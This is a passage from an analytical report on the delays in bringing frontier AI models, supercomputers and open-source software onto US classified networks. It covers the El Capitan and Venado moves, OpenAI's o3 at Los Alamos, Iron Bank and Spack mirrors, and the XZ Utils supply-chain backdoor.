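The table gives a range for Opus 4.8 because AWS's *Claude Opus 4.8* dates the public launch to May 28, 2026, but AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026) gives only a month, July, for its arrival in GovCloud. That range includes the 54 days that another Claude model took to reach a classified region, so the classified region received its model about as quickly as the unclassified government region did. Secrecy may have added very little to the delay in that case.

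The 54 days probably understate the Secret region's usual delay. Sonnet 4.5 arrived on the day Bedrock opened there, and a provider will naturally launch a service with a recent model. Claude had been reaching classified networks by another route since a 2024 deal between Anthropic, AWS and the software company Palantir. Bedrock opened in the Secret region with only three models, one of which just turns text into numbers for searching. The delay for each later model would be a better test, and the Pentagon's 2026 order to field new models within 30 days addresses that delay.

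Faster releases have also offset part of the improvement. In 2023, a leading lab's frontier releases came about 170 days apart, so a lag of 415 days left classified users about two and a half releases behind. In 2026, the gap between releases is 49 days, so a lag of 54 days leaves them about one release behind. The lag has fallen by 87% when measured in days, but by only a little more than half when measured in releases.

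### Who may administer the systems

Cloud providers employ engineers worldwide, and the person who knows a service best may not be American. ProPublica notes that the Pentagon allows only US citizens with security clearances to access its most sensitive data, and that since 2011 companies selling cloud services to the government have had to show how they would give their staff the necessary access approvals and background checks.

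In July 2025, ProPublica revealed how Microsoft had worked around this limit. For nearly a decade, the company had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with clearances, who entered the commands for them. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful, and that the arrangement had been critical to Microsoft winning the government's cloud business.

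The reporting shows that a provider will accept a serious security risk to keep the help of its ordinary engineers. It does not show that engineers in China worked on Microsoft's Secret or Top Secret regions, because the systems it described held unclassified data, at IL4 and IL5.

Microsoft responded within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems, and insisted that it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon and found that it didn't mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

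Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 the Pentagon issued a formal warning to Microsoft and ordered an audit and an investigation. The rule that followed in September was narrower than Hegseth's statement. According to ProPublica, it bans personnel based in China and requires companies to record maintenance by their foreign engineers, which implies that engineers in other countries may continue this work.

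Operators of a classified region have to make more repairs without hands-on help from outside engineers. If a new model's serving software crashes there and the model maker's engineers have no clearance, a cleared operator has to try each fix they suggest and report back. On the public cloud, the same engineers could test ten fixes in an afternoon. A provider can avoid most of this back-and-forth by getting a few of the engineers cleared beforehand.

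### Planned capacity for classified AI

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, with construction starting in 2026. Customers could train, customize and run models on either Nvidia's chips or Amazon's own. Anthropic would spend about $50 billion on computing and infrastructure in five quarters at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

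Only part of the 1.3 gigawatts would be available for classified work, because the total includes GovCloud. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity. AWS has six government regions: two Top Secret, two Secret and two in GovCloud. As an illustration, an equal split would give each region about 217 megawatts, and the four classified regions about 870 megawatts in total.

The Army's plans are larger, but most of the planned capacity is for commercial use. In March 2026, it chose two companies for exclusive negotiations to build data centers on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for everything, including their own power and water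 systems, and the Army was considering 50-year leases, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Fort Bliss would start with about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027 and reach 3 gigawatts by 2029. Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. Dugway would have 1 gigawatt and open in fiscal 2029. According to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, the Army would be entitled to a percentage of the capacity at both sites. The Army has not announced the percentage or how much of its share would be for classified work.

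These dates may slip. According to a letter from the local member of Congress to the Secretary of the Army, in May 2026 the Army expected to finish the environmental review of Fort Bliss by the end of the year and had not completed its assessments of how to protect the site from attack (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). Any data hall meant for classified work would also need accreditation. The Army is nevertheless looking for more sites, and has invited proposals, due by January 18, 2027, for power plants and data centers at nine bases (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

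Companies are already planning AI campuses on the scale of these entire programs. Near Fort Bliss, Oracle and OpenAI are building a campus for which Oracle wants 2.45 gigawatts of power, and Meta is building another that will need 1 gigawatt. On the even split above, Amazon's four classified regions together would gain less capacity than Meta's site. The four regions also could not easily work as one cluster, since Top Secret data may not enter a Secret region.

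The first stage at Fort Bliss would still be large by the standards of a few years ago. If each Blackwell-class chip and its share of the supporting equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the stage's 100 megawatts would run 50,000 to 67,000 chips, at least three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The military's share is not public, but a tenth would be 5,000 to 6,700 chips, which would be plenty for fine-tuning and for serving models to thousands of analysts but far too few for frontier pretraining.

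## El Capitan and Venado: two weapons-laboratory supercomputers moved to classified networks

The US nuclear weapons laboratories buy and run their own classified supercomputers. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and the laboratories now use simulations to check that aging warheads would still work. Two of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California and Los Alamos in New Mexico, installed large new machines in 2024. Each ran its machine on an open network first and moved it to a classified one in 2025, which allows a comparison between the time needed to get a large computer working and the time needed to bring it into a classified environment.

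### El Capitan's year on the open network

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its El Capitan supercomputer can do more than two quintillion calculations a second. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with more than 44,000 AMD chips, each combining a conventional processor with a graphics processor of the kind used in AI training. Livermore bought El Capitan mainly for weapons simulations, but it has nearly three times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3.

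*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how Livermore prepared the machine. HPE delivered the first compute nodes, the individual computers that make up the system, in March 2024 and the last in May. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an open network. Livermore accepted the machine in October, which meant HPE had substantially met its contract terms. El Capitan joined the classified environment in March 2025, and Livermore's count of jobs run before the move goes through March 16.

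Livermore had set conditions for calling El Capitan ready. HPE had to finish the installation and run benchmarks ranging from molecular dynamics to neural networks. Livermore had to run at least three unclassified applications from the weapons program and write instructions for users at all three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia).

Ares, one of the applications run on El Capitan, used 97.5 billion cells to simulate two fluids mixing. On 2,048 nodes, it had four times the throughput it had achieved on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor. Another code, Miranda, used 4,096 El Capitan nodes for a detailed wind-tunnel simulation.

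### Why Livermore debugged the machine in the open

LeGendre and Bertsch don't explain why the open work came first, but the rules for classified facilities suggest some reasons, most obviously that the people who built the machine could work on it freely. HPE's engineers had 13 project teams and 144 milestones, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan's cables took months to install, while five or six people can cable a smaller system in a few days. Upgrading the firmware, the low-level software inside each component, was also much harder at this scale. In a classified room, escorts and limits on sharing error logs would have slowed all of this work.

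El Capitan was also the first machine to use its model of AMD chip, so some of its problems were new to everyone. Most of a standard server's faults are usually known before a classified customer receives it, but a customer receiving a new design needs the designers nearby for longer.

Some faults appear only when thousands of nodes work together. When a large job starts, every node looks for the same software libraries on a shared file system, and the requests can overwhelm it, slowing the job and anyone else using the same files. Livermore addressed this with Spindle, a program that finds the files a job needs and copies them to storage on each node. El Capitan was the first system to run Spindle by default, and staff had to adapt it to many kinds of applications, including AI jobs. They could not have tested this fully on a small machine.

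Livermore could do so much in the open because a simulation code can be unclassified even when the weapon design it simulates is secret. An AI lab could divide its work the same way, but the weapons laboratories have long experience of doing so and a set of unclassified problems large enough to exercise the whole machine.

Connecting a machine to a classified network is also hard to reverse, because the laboratory would have to erase or destroy any storage that had held weapons data before reconnecting the machine to an open network. Work that is much easier on an open network is therefore best done before the move.

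### Fixing problems after the move

After the move, a crash can leave weapons data in the machine's memory and logs, so staff have to reproduce the fault with unclassified inputs before they can show it to engineers without clearances.

Livermore staff can test updates on Tuolumne, an unclassified supercomputer that stands next to El Capitan and uses the same AMD chips but has roughly a tenth as many nodes. Tuolumne was the tenth-fastest supercomputer in the world when a reporter visited for ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*. If an update fails there, the vendor can examine the failure, and staff can install the update on El Capitan only when it works. HPE also has a field engineer at Livermore to help with daily operations.

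Shared software makes results from one machine more useful on another. El Capitan is the first of the weapons program's flagship machines to run TOSS, an operating system based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux that the three weapons laboratories maintain together. A fix that one laboratory makes for TOSS can help the others, although each new version still has to cross the air gap.

The scheduler, Flux, decides which jobs run on which nodes. El Capitan is the largest system to use it so far. The developers extended Flux to cope with hardware failures. When it detects a faulty node, it stops giving that node new work, so the rest of the machine can continue. This is especially useful when staff cannot log in from home.

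Livermore's compiler tools, which turn source code into programs the chips can run, correct common user mistakes and work around known bugs. This helps users but can hide the original fault from the vendor. LeGendre and Bertsch therefore recommend reproducing bugs with HPE's own tools, which users can load directly, so that HPE can run the same test in its own offices.

Tuolumne, the sister machine, is too small to reproduce a problem that appears only on 4,000 nodes. For an AI lab, a cluster a tenth the size of the main one would add about 10% to the hardware bill and would catch most software errors. It would be less useful when a training run became unstable only at full size, the kind of failure that wastes the most computing time.

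### How much of the delay came from classification

El Capitan moved to the classified environment ten months after its last nodes arrived. Only a small part of that time can clearly be attributed to the move itself.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last nodes to acceptance | May to October 2024 | 5 months | Ordinary commissioning |
| Acceptance to the end of the open job count | October 2024 to March 16, 2025 | 5 months | Testing and open use before the move |
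| Change of network | March 16 to March 31, 2025 | Up to 15 days | Classification |

An unclassified machine would also have needed the five months before acceptance. If the job count ended when the machine left the open network, the move to the classified network took at most 15 days.

It is harder to tell how much of the five months after acceptance was due to classification. Scientists were already using El Capitan, but without a separate classified network, weapons designers could have started work as soon as it was stable. Classification therefore delayed them by between two weeks and five and a half months. The delay was probably well below the maximum, because some of that time would have gone on finding faults anyway.

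Paperwork does not seem to have delayed the move. El Capitan moved six months before Livermore's deadline for certifying that it was ready, which was September 30, 2025. LeGendre and Bertsch wrote their summary in July. They do not say separately how long security approval took, and it may have gone on during the open testing.

Classification may also have added time after the move. El Capitan had already been through an early-user stage on the open network in 2024, but in July 2025 the people using it for classified work were still "early users". Some repetition is unavoidable, because classified codes and data can expose faults that the open ones did not.

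Private companies can be much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, according to Nvidia. Training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. At Livermore, administrators first got access to El Capitan about three months after the first nodes, and acceptance came after about seven months. El Capitan was on an open network for all seven months, so a classified network cannot explain most of the difference.

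The two projects are not very alike, though. Colossus used a chip that had been on sale for more than a year, while El Capitan's was new. A company can start training on part of a cluster while engineers are still connecting the rest, but Livermore's acceptance date came after tests of the whole system. El Capitan had to run many different codes for three laboratories, whereas Colossus had one main job. Even before it joined a classified network, El Capitan was at a weapons laboratory, where visits may take longer to arrange.

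Frontier, an unclassified supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a fairer comparison because HPE and AMD built it too. It took about a year and a half to go from its last cabinet to full use by scientists, longer than El Capitan took to reach the classified network. HPE's staff said lessons from Frontier helped them at Livermore, so El Capitan had an easier start. Still, very large machines with new chips can take this long even when they are unclassified.

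### OpenAI's model weights arrive at Los Alamos

Los Alamos received Venado in March 2024 and expected it to be fully functional by early summer, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Unveils Venado Supercomputer*. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to AI, about a sixth of the number Meta used for Llama 3, and another 920 for conventional computing.

Venado spent about a year on open research. One team used it to train a model with three billion parameters, or adjustable weights, to predict how materials break (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, 2025). The model covered five materials, including steel, shale and a high explosive.

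On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install on Venado one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory would move the machine to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the model would be "o1 or another o-series model", and Microsoft would help deploy it. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and help review how the laboratories used the model in nuclear security.

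The agreement's flexible wording let the laboratory take o3, which OpenAI had released by the time Venado was ready. If the agreement had named only o3's predecessor, o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024, the laboratory might have started classified work with a model four months older.

Joshua Keating toured Los Alamos in January 2026 for *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Vox published that April. He reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The guards were protecting OpenAI's trade secret, since the weights had not yet been exposed to nuclear data. The trip to New Mexico need not have taken more than a day, so having to carry the weights across the air gap by hand can explain only a tiny part of the months it took to put the model into classified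 use.

### When Venado changed networks

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. In mid-May 2025, Los Alamos described Venado as moving to one, and one of the laboratory's directors, Mark Chadwick, said the move had "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after changing networks "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and reports that Venado was used for general science before then.

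The laboratory was probably moving the machine by mid-May and had finished by August 28. Vox's date may refer to the start of weapons research. Moving a machine to a new network involves disconnecting it, connecting it to the new one, approving it and admitting users, so people may reasonably give different dates for the move.

It is unclear how long Venado was unavailable during its move. Researchers could have lost it for 15 weeks if staff took it off the open network in mid-May and admitted classified users only in late August, or for four weeks at most if the whole move happened in August. El Capitan's move took about two weeks or less.

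### Venado's model lag

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. Its weights reached Los Alamos in May, 15 to 45 days later. The laboratory announced classified use 134 days after the release, so the model lag was at most that long. If Vox's August date is right, the lag was at least 107 days.

This was much shorter than the 415 days for GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, although classified users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later waited only 54 days. Set-up was also quicker. Los Alamos announced the agreement and, 210 days later, announced that o3 was running, while Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing its first system. Los Alamos already had a working supercomputer, a classified network and hundreds of potential users with clearances.

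OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos made its announcement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, described the models on Venado only as OpenAI's "latest o-series" (NNSA, 2025).

Model lag also measures only the first day of service, and a model that arrives promptly can still become old if nobody replaces it. Vox's April 2026 article describes o3 and no later model. If o3 was still in use then, it was almost a year old, or about seven releases behind at the pace of a leading lab. Newer models may have arrived, since a Los Alamos National Laboratory headline marking the first year of the partnership reports increased use of AI models on Venado. But o3 is the last model that the laboratory's announcements about Venado name.

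Replacing a model should be easier than installing the first one. The chips, network and user accounts are already there, and staff can keep the old model running while they test the new one. Los Alamos would still need OpenAI to agree to another delivery, and someone would have to check that the new model worked with any software the laboratory had built around the old one.

### Immediate demand and interrupted research

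Scientists at all three laboratories use the model from their desks, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. He gave no usage figures, but the reaction suggests that cleared scientists had wanted such a tool for some time and could not use the public version for classified work.

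Nvidia reports that Los Alamos also runs an AI agent called URSA on Venado, which can plan experiments, run simulations, analyze the results and choose what to do next. If scientists use it for classified work, they have some of the automation that has sped up private labs, without sending anything outside.

Even on the classified network, the model could not access all of the laboratory's secret data. Grider showed Vox a robotic tape library holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. Anyone who wanted the model to use that data would presumably need further approval.

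Vox reports that moving Venado also cut off a number of scientific projects that were still under way. During its open year, researchers had used the machine to study new materials, DNA and the reliability of the electricity grid. Scientists without clearances could not use it on the classified network, and those with clearances would have had trouble getting their results out for publication.

Livermore could avoid some of this disruption because it had Tuolumne. Los Alamos had other open machines, including Chicoma, but none that could directly replace Venado.

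The open year was productive for open science, but it also meant that weapons researchers started with older chips, and supercomputers age quickly. Grider said that their average life has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. Venado had been at Los Alamos for about 17 months, or 28% to 47% of the current lifespan, when the laboratory announced classified use of o3.

### Mission and Vision

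Los Alamos has ordered two supercomputers so that classified and unclassified research no longer have to share one. In October 2025, the laboratory announced that Mission would do only classified work and Vision would do unclassified work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Both would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and have similar AI capabilities. The laboratory expected both in 2027 if Congress funded them.

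Neither machine is operating yet. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment. The only hardware due in summer 2026 was a first Nvidia processor for testing, although Vox reported that April that the machines would debut that summer.

Mission has three parts. Starlight will run finished AI models, Sandstone will handle AI training and some simulations, and Ranger will run the most complex simulations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) gives the following schedule:

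| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | Delivery of Starlight |
| January to March 2027 | Delivery of small systems for early access, testing and development |
| August 2027 | Delivery of Hermes, a system for checking that applications still work correctly after changes |
| September 2027 | Delivery of Ranger and Sandstone |
| March 2028 | Start of regular classified use |

Six months from the main delivery to regular classified use would be fast. El Capitan took ten months after its last nodes arrived just to join the classified environment. The small systems should help by letting programmers find faults before the main machine arrives, though Livermore also had three early systems. The schedule may already have slipped a little, since in October 2025 Los Alamos expected Mission to be operational in 2027, but "operational" might have meant something less than regular classified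 use.

Scheduling a supercomputer as a single unit can delay the part that matters most for AI, which in Mission's case is Starlight. Starlight has 144 Rubin chips in two racks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reports that each chip has more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's, so together they would match about 1,700 Venado chips, or two-thirds of that machine. If Starlight has to wait for the rest of Mission before joining the classified network, 16 months will pass between its delivery and regular classified use. The laboratory could shorten that wait by moving Starlight separately.

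Vision should play the same role at Los Alamos that Tuolumne plays at Livermore, and perhaps a larger one, since its AI capabilities will be close to Mission's. Nvidia describes Vision as a place to test methods and train models before moving into "higher-consequence work". Los Alamos is also getting a third machine, Veritas, to test some of the technology for the larger systems.

The laboratory says Sandstone will be able to train models with more than 500 billion parameters. That would give the weapons program a classified machine built partly for large-scale AI training, rather than one used mainly for simulations or for running a model trained elsewhere. But researchers doing classified work will not have regular access until 2028. Vision's users, whose work is unclassified, are not due to get the same chips until at least 2027, so most of the wait comes from ordering, building and testing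 a new supercomputer.

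## Bringing open-source software into an air-gapped network

Livermore and Los Alamos had to move each of their supercomputers to a classified network only once, but the software on those machines keeps changing because researchers want new packages and administrators have to fix security flaws in old ones. Volunteers and companies around the world maintain much of this software as open source, which anyone may read, copy and change. On an open network, one command installs a package in seconds. Behind an air gap, it has to go through a series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can mean starting again.

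### From the public internet to a classified machine

Suppose a researcher on a classified cluster wants a new library that lets training runs use less memory. Someone on the open network first has to list everything the library needs. The list is often long because each dependency may have dependencies of its own. *Managing HPC Software Complexity with Spack* (Scott, 2026) reports that LBANN, a Livermore program for training neural networks on supercomputers, consists of 71 packages with 188 dependencies. Farber reports that E4S, a collection of scientific software from a Department of Energy project, has around 100 packages that use nearly 500 more.

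The same person downloads the right version of each package and compares its checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) with the published one. Scanners then check the files for viruses and known vulnerabilities, a reviewer judges the results, and an official approves the software for the classified network. After the files cross the air gap, staff inside may have to rebuild the software for the cluster's chips before they test it.

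Moving software across the air gap can be the quickest step. Livermore Computing, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, has a one-way electronic link from its open network to its classified ones. Files typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes. For very large transfers, operators can carry tapes from one system to the other, generally within four hours. According to an older Livermore Computing bulletin, tape transfers happen only during working hours.

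Livermore's link is fast, but it changes every hyphen in a file name to an underscore. Python's installer uses those hyphens to separate a package's name from its version, so it would reject many files renamed this way. Users can avoid the problem by packing everything into a single archive before sending it.

Sending information out is slower. Normally, only text files may leave, and a trained classifier must confirm that each contains nothing secret. The transfer then takes another hour or two. A researcher might therefore import a package in 15 minutes but wait until the next day to send out the error log showing why it failed. If the only problem is a missing public package, its name is unlikely to be secret, so the researcher can usually look it up outside without sending the log.

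Any Livermore user can get permission to send files in and is responsible for checking them for malware, though other laboratory rules may require a review first. Review seems to take much longer elsewhere. Ober's *The Disconnected Pipeline*, one practitioner's personal white paper, estimates that getting a new library can take three to four weeks in a classified setting because of manual review and transfer. Livermore also has an air gap, so any weeks-long delay elsewhere is probably due to the facility's procedures and equipment rather than the air gap itself.

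### Iron Bank: shared scanning and review

The Pentagon tries to avoid repeating the same checks for every program by sharing the results through Iron Bank, a public repository of containers. Platform One, an Air Force software organization, runs it. According to Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the repository has more than 1,000 containers, all free to use.

Iron Bank's *Getting Started* explains how to add a container to Iron Bank. A contributor, often the company that makes the software, submits a form, and Iron Bank's staff prioritize the request and create a place for the code. The contributor rebuilds the container on top of one Iron Bank has already checked, and lists the address and checksum of every file the build will download. An automated system builds the container and scans it for viruses, exposed passwords and known vulnerabilities. The contributor fixes as many problems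 as possible and justifies the rest. Iron Bank's reviewers then check the work, and can send it back at any stage. According to Iron Bank's *Onboarding Services*, the most common mistakes at one early check are wrong names and missing files such as the license.

Iron Bank also requires the build itself to run without an internet connection. A build that needs an unlisted download therefore fails on the open network, where someone can easily fix it, rather than inside the air gap.

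Iron Bank does not publish a typical time for adding a container, and says that contributors are responsible for doing the work. But its *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets deadlines of five days to justify a critical vulnerability and 15 to fix it, compared with 60 and 360 days for a minor one.

Updates are quicker than first submissions. According to Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs*, a new version becomes available as soon as it passes the automated build, and contributors can justify any new vulnerabilities afterwards. If they miss the deadlines for doing so, Iron Bank marks the container as non-compliant but leaves it in the repository. An AI team that uses only containers already in the repository could therefore get new versions almost as fast as a private lab, at least on the open network.

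The container still has to reach the classified network, because the repository is available only at IL2, the level for public information. Iron Bank's *Overview* states that its containers do not come with an ATO. Each program has to decide whether to accept the container on its own system, so several programs may review the same software.

Platform One's leader, Brian Viola, said in AFCEA's *Platform One Goes Secret* (2024) that weapons programs had to move containers to classified networks themselves. The Air Force had no cross-domain system that all of its programs could use. Viola wanted to send selected containers to classified networks automatically once or twice a day. That would bring a new version to the Secret network within about a day of its release on Iron Bank.

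The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, has since opened a faster route. It can now send software from its unclassified development system to its Secret one through an AWS cross-domain service. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) presents this as an alternative to burning CDs by hand, but does not give transfer times.

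A whole application takes longer than a package because it needs its own approval. Second Front, a company that sells help with this process, says one customer got an application accredited at IL6 and running on a classified network in under 12 months. That is probably faster than most, since the example is a success story on the vendor's own website.

Some of Iron Bank's rules make it awkward to use for large AI models. A container cannot exceed 20 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, that is enough for a model of about 20 billion weights, but a trillion-weight model needs 50 times as much space. Iron Bank also does not accept containers that exist only to carry files from one environment to another. A team could use it for the software that runs a large model but would need another route for the weights.

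### Spack: building from an offline mirror

Containers are also less convenient on supercomputers, where code suited to the exact chips can run 10 to 100 times as fast as code that isn't, according to Scott. The weapons laboratories often build their software on the machine that will run it. Many of their programmers use Spack, a package manager that Livermore created over a decade ago. Spack can install from a mirror, a local copy of the packages it would otherwise download.

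Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* describes how to make one for a particular project:

1. On the open network, a user lists the software the project needs. Spack chooses a compatible version of every dependency and records its choices in a file.
2. Spack downloads each package in that file and compares its checksum with the one on record.
3. The user carries the resulting folder to the classified network and tells the copy of Spack there to use it.
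4. Spack builds everything from the folder.

Spack normally downloads a few programs when someone first uses it, including the one that works out which versions are compatible. It can't do this behind an air gap, so Spack's *Bootstrapping* gives a separate command for collecting them in advance. France's atomic energy commission uses the same procedure, and CEA-HPC's *Using spack* opens it with a reminder, in capital letters, to check that both sides of the air gap have the same version of Spack.

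Small mismatches matter because a single incompatible package can stop an entire project from building, as Spack's creator, Todd Gamblin, told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023). A failed build is obvious, but Scott warns that software can also appear to work and produce subtle errors later. For an AI team, that might mean a training run that finishes normally but produces a slightly worse model, and the team could spend weeks blaming the idea it was testing.

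Builds can also take a long time. Spack can save and reuse finished builds, which speeds up installation, according to Auten and Epperly in *The Road to El Capitan*. Livermore could make these builds on Tuolumne, the unclassified machine with the same chips as El Capitan, and transfer them ready to run. Compiler bugs are harder to handle because a bug may appear only with classified code that the vendor's engineers cannot see.

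Mirroring software packages can still leave staff with a lot of manual work. *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022) describes how Sandia used a Spack mirror to copy the supporting software for Hydra, a Livermore physics code, to its own computers. Staff had to synchronize the mirror by hand and agree on versions by email. Some Python packages were not in Spack, so the team managed them with a second tool. This would be a bigger problem for AI researchers, who rely heavily on Python. The team also could not see Hydra's source code, so it tested two representative libraries from the supporting software instead. A lab with secret training code could use the same approach to let people without clearances prepare its supporting software.

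Sandia has also tried to reduce the amount of software it has to keep consistent. *Advanced Simulation and Computing DevOps Unified Environment at Sandia National Laboratories* (Strack and Warnock, 2023) describes a common set of 34 compilers, libraries and other tools for the lab's open, secure and classified networks. The set serves 31 teams with more than 200 developers. Sandia had tried several times before to create one, but standardizing was hard, partly because every team used a different configuration. A program that works on the open network is much more likely to work on the classified one when both have the same tools.

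### The cost of a missing package

Suppose an AI team needs 200 packages, and each has a 1% chance of being missing from the mirror or being the wrong version. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The average transfer has two missing or incorrect packages, but even one may stop the software from working.

The delay depends on how the team responds. Suppose each transfer takes three working days, including review, and each replacement package also has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the team finds all the faults after the first attempt and corrects them together, it needs an average of 1.9 transfers. If each fault becomes visible only after the previous one is fixed, as often happens when a build stops at the first error, the average rises to 3.0. The worst approach is to download all 200 packages again each time. Public packages change constantly, so each new download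 could introduce new faults while fixing old ones. If every package has a 1% chance of being wrong in each download, the team would need an average of 7.5 transfers, which would take more than four weeks.

The team can catch most faults before the first transfer by building and testing the complete bundle on an open-network machine that has the same system as the classified cluster and is disconnected from the internet. If this catches 95% of the faults, the first transfer will work 90% of the time.

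To see the effect on loop time, suppose a turn of the iteration loop normally takes one working day and one turn in ten needs a new bundle. In the last column of the table, Livermore's 15-minute link replaces the three-day transfer, and there is no wait for review.

| Approach | Average transfers | Wait at 3 working days each | Average loop time | Wait at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download everything again after each failure | 7.5 | 22.4 days | 3.2 days | 1.9 hours |
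| Fix one fault per transfer | 3.0 | 9.1 days | 1.9 days | 45 minutes |
| Fix all known faults together | 1.9 | 5.7 days | 1.6 days | 28 minutes |
| Test the complete bundle first | 1.1 | 3.3 days | 1.3 days | 16 minutes |

Testing the bundle first cuts the wait beyond the first three-day transfer to 0.3 days, compared with 2.7 days for fixing all known faults together. The table leaves out the time spent on the test, which might be a few hours, and treats faults as independent. Real faults tend to cluster because one wrong version can break several packages at once, so the first transfer would probably succeed more than 13% of the time, even with the same average number of faults.

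When a software transfer takes 15 minutes, the worst approach takes less than two hours, so a facility can tolerate many mistakes. It has to prepare each transfer carefully if a transfer takes three days.

A facility can also avoid many waits by importing packages before anyone asks for them. Spack has more than 8,900 packages, and its mirror command downloads every package archive for which it has a checksum unless the user gives it a list. But someone has to keep this collection up to date and may have to review software that nobody will use. A new package that a researcher reads about today would still be missing.

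### Policy on open-source and foreign code

Pentagon policy generally encourages programs to use open-source software. In a January 2022 memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer told programs to adopt existing government or open-source software where they could, then consider commercial products, and write new software only if neither would work. The memo also warned that code from outside maintainers could give an adversary a way into critical systems.

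A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps officials manage that risk by listing the packages inside a piece of software and their versions. When researchers discover a flaw in a package, a facility can search its SBOMs to find which systems contain that package. Iron Bank produces an SBOM for every container, and Spack has been able to produce them since version 1.2, released in June 2026. Reviewers cannot use an SBOM to judge whether the people who maintain a package are trustworthy.

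The Pentagon planned to use SBOMs to replace some of its manual reviews, as part of a wider attempt to speed up ATOs. In spring 2025, Katie Arrington, who was then performing the duties of chief information officer, launched the Software Fast Track effort and gave officials 90 days to design it. Under the plan, vendors would supply SBOMs, independent assessors would check their security, and automated tools would help officials review the evidence. Officials did not say at the launch how long approvals were taking, so it is hard to measure how much time the effort has saved. The effort was also aimed mainly at vendors, and many open-source packages have no vendor to supply an SBOM.

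Limits on foreign code became stricter in July 2025, when Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to buy hardware or software that was open to an adversary's influence and put its missions at risk. The order followed ProPublica's report on Microsoft's engineers in China. It is easier to apply to commercial products than to an open-source package with contributors in dozens of countries, some of whom use only a screen name.

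A month later, the security firm Hunted Labs reported that a Russian employee of the technology company Yandex was the only maintainer of fast-glob, a small tool for finding files. More than 30 of the Pentagon's prebuilt software packages included it. Hunted Labs found nothing malicious in the code. Replacing every package of this kind would be a lot of work, because tools like fast-glob usually arrive as dependencies of other software. A facility could instead keep a version it has already inspected and stop accepting updates automatically, though it would then have to fix any new flaws itself.

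### The XZ Utils attack

The attack on XZ Utils, a file-compression tool in most versions of Linux, shows why officials worry about maintainers. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, this person released a version with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker remotely take control of affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on an open network five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long. By then, it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few computers in everyday use.

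Routine checks would probably have missed the backdoor during those five weeks. The checksum would have matched because the attacker had published the official release, and vulnerability scanners look mainly for flaws that someone has already reported. An SBOM would have listed XZ Utils as an ordinary component, although it would have been useful afterwards for finding affected machines.

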